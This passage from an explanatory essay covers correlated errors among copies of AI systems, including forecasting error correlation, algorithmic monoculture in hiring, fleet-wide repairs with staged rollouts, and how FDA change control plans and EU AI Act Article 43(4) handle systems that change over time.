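Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated probabilities for 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors, which would be 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall exactly together, averaged 0.771. It was slightly higher after the researchers excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. For averages of equally good forecasts, one can convert a correlation r into a number of independent forecasters. If there are n forecasters, they are worth

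n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2, whereas three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, but it takes this range from earlier research. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on the questions, and the comparison between models and people is only rough.

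### The same judge everywhere

Copies can also fail together when they are used separately. Suppose good applicants apply to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given applicant is 0.1 percent. If the employers use copies of one system that make identical errors, the chance is 10 percent. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second all three employers reject the same people. When a whole field uses one algorithm, or algorithms that share components, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

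*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether sharing components makes it more likely that the same people get bad outcomes from every system. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but results for systems built on the same large pretrained model were mixed and depended considerably on how developers adapted it. Two companies that fine-tune copies of one model may therefore not reject the same applicants, but they cannot assume that their decisions are independent.

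*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) argues that a shared algorithm carries risks even without an unexpected shock. People often worry that such an algorithm will work well in normal times but fail badly after a shock. The paper uses a mathematical model of hiring in which each firm chooses between its own ranking of the applicants and a common algorithmic one.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the case against monoculture is weaker than it looks. It warns against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. It also doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. In the example of the three employers, monoculture does have this effect when compared with equally accurate, independent judgments. But employers who decide for themselves may share a prejudice, and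 replacing their judgments with one fairer algorithm could reduce how many people every employer rejects.

The paper also finds that monoculture could affect people's control over their own prospects in opposite ways. It may make it harder for applicants to work for a better outcome, or too easy for them to learn how to get a good result from the algorithm without becoming better at the job.

### One repair for every copy

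An error that all copies share is at least easier to find. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks and each robot does a hundred tasks a day. The fault would appear about once every three years in a single robot, but about once a day among a thousand copies. If someone notices and reports the first case, engineers can start another instance from the same checkpoint, give it the same input, and study the fault without waiting for it to happen again in someone's home.

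Engineers can send one repair to every copy, in minutes if the weights are still identical and the connection is fast. If a thousand households each had a different design of robot, engineers would learn little about the others from an accident with one, and would have to examine each design separately. The advantage of a shared repair weakens when the copies have learned different things, because a change that works in one may have a different effect in another.

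A bad repair can reach every copy as easily as a good one. Stefik and Price compare writing test cases and patching whatever fails to "a game of whack-a-mole", because a patch can have side effects and new problems can appear in other situations. Developers should therefore repeat the old tests after a repair, including tests of behavior they did not mean to change.

It also makes sense to send the repaired version to a few copies first. If ten robots use it and each does a hundred tasks a day, they complete 3,000 tasks in three days, as many as in the original test, and under real conditions. If something goes wrong, the other 990 robots still have the old version.

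### Rules for systems that change

Regulators normally examine one version of a system, so a system that keeps changing is difficult to approve. If every change needed a new approval, a manufacturer might leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay. But if changes never needed approval, the version that regulators examined would soon be one that nobody uses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices with AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Commenting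 on the first final version of the guidance, from December 2024, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) wrote that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

The manufacturer of a program that detects eye disease, for instance, might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras. The plan could require every new version to reach a fixed accuracy on pictures from both old and new cameras before any clinic receives it. By approving the plan, the FDA would approve a procedure for testing versions that do not yet exist.

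The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr explains is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This applies even if the modified system stays with its current user, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, an unofficial copy of the provision.

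Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider, usually the developer, determined them in advance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Schnurr points out that these changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, so the provider cannot simply announce that the system will learn. Changes outside the learned state can also be substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may require another assessment.

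Much depends on how broadly the provider defines the first assessment, since a broader one covers more later changes. Schnurr leaves open how the rules would treat several common cases, including routine retraining that slightly shifts a hiring program's accuracy for different groups. In the hospital example, the new risk scores would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the vendor had declared the change in advance. The plan for one system can therefore permit an update that makes another system worse.

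The EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests of aspects that a change leaves unaffected, even when the change is substantial. This makes sense for a machine with separate parts, where a new door handle does not affect the brakes. The rule is harder to apply to a neural network, because the same weights serve many purposes and people may not know in advance which abilities a change will affect.

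The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the requirements that systems are assessed against. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU's product safety laws. The rule on modifications should therefore have little effect before those dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives some providers a reason not to change an old design.

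Plans of this kind work best when one new version replaces all the copies, because the developer can test that version before sending it out. If a thousand copies learn separately, there are soon a thousand versions, and testing each on 3,000 tasks would mean running three million tasks. The developer could instead test a random sample of the copies. If 59 copies all pass, the developer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the thousand would fail the same test, but about 50 copies in use could still be unsatisfactory.
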